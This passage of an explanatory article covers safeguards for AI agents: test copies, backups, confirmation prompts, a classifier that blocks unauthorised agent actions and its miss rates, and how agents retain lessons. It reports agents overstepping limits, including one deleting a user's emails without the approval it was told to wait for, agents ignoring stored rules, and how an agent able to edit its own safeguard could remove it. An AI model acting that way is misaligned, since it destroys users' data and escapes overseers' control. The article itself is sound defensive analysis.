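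Recording events isn't enough either. Waymo's monitoring captured the first school-bus case in September, but engineers needed several more before they recognised a pattern. For software agents, the equivalent would be to log every message sent, file deleted and form submitted, and have someone check the log against what the user asked for.

### Undo, or ask first

Developers can rely less on detecting mistakes by treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones. An agent may edit a draft freely, because the user can restore the old version, but a payment or a message to a stranger may be impossible to take back.

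An irreversible action, such as ordering the wrong sandwich, is not always catastrophic, and undoing an action does not always undo its harm. For example, an agent might make a company's private files public. Someone can change the setting back with one click, but others may have already copied the files. Whether an action is reversible in practice depends on how quickly someone notices it.

Three safeguards are common:

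- **A test copy.** The agent works on a duplicate of the database or website, and a person or a separate program decides which changes reach the real one. This gives the agent something close to the resets of a simulator. It fails if the copy can still send real emails or charge real cards.
- **A backup.** Before a risky step, the system saves a version that the user can restore. The user loses at most the work done since then, provided that the agent cannot delete the backup as well. A backup cannot recall a message.
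- **Confirmation.** The agent pauses before a deletion, a payment or a message and waits for the user to agree. This works for actions that nobody can undo, but it requires the agent to recognise them and the user to read the request.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) measured the first of these requirements in an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 troublesome errors in 100 typical tasks. The user could have corrected eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, such as an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder on the wrong date.

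OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before risky actions. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, a large improvement. But if an agent attempted a harmful, irreversible action in one task out of 1,000, and asking always prevented the harm, one task in 12,500 would still end in harm at that rate. A service that handles a million tasks a day would have 80 such cases daily.

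User approval is also a weak safeguard. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate is not itself a mistake, but people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

Anthropic therefore built a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, for example by deleting things without permission. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

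Both rates matter in long sessions. An agent that takes 100 ordinary actions has about a one in three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). This is a minor delay if the agent can find another way or ask the user. Failing to block a deletion can be much worse, so a developer might accept more false alarms for actions without a backup and fewer for edits that the user can undo.

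The measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic are not directly comparable, because OpenAI tested whether an agent asked before risky steps, while Anthropic tested whether a separate model caught steps the user had not authorised. Neither error rate is low enough to leave a company's only copy of its data to the agent's judgement. Making deletion reversible by default is safer, because it protects the data even when the agent and the user both misjudge the action.

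### Where an agent keeps its lessons

Separate databases and backups work even if the agent learns nothing. Other corrections require the agent to behave differently next time, and most agents built on language models cannot do this by themselves.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. In most products they stay fixed while people use the model. Within a session, the agent can also use its *context*, the text it is currently processing, which includes the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps. If a user explains on Monday that the agent must never delete a certain folder, the explanation becomes part of that session's context. A new session on Tuesday starts with the same weights but without the explanation.

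The chance of the mistake therefore stays the same from day to day. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder in one session out of 5,000, and a company runs 1,000 sessions a day. The company will lose a folder about every five days for as long as it uses that model, however often people complain to the agent. A learning agent such as a deep Q-network would at least make the mistake less often for a while.

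Fixed weights have one advantage: no further training can weaken a lesson, so a rule stored in a file will be word for word the same a year later. Developers commonly keep such rules in an instruction file that the agent loads at the start of every session, or in a searchable memory from which it retrieves notes that seem relevant. A searchable memory can hold many more lessons, but it fails if the search does not match the new situation to the old mistake.

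Even a rule that the agent has loaded can drop out of its context during a long session. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing emails to an agent called OpenClaw. Yue had asked it to suggest which messages to delete and to do nothing without approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its context, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, where it should have been from the start.

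The model may also ignore a stored rule, as the coding agent in Dai and Wang's tests sometimes did. For a minor error, such as using the wrong date format, a note in a file is probably enough. The system around the model should enforce a lesson about an irreparable loss, either by withholding a permission from the agent or by running a program that rejects the harmful command. The agent should also be unable to edit this safeguard, or it could remove it through the same kind of mistake the safeguard is meant to prevent.

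Developers can also use recorded mistakes to train the next version of a model, which puts the lesson into its weights. This can help in situations that no written rule covers, but further training may weaken the lesson. A company that replaces the model should therefore keep the old permissions until it has tested the new model on the recorded mistakes.
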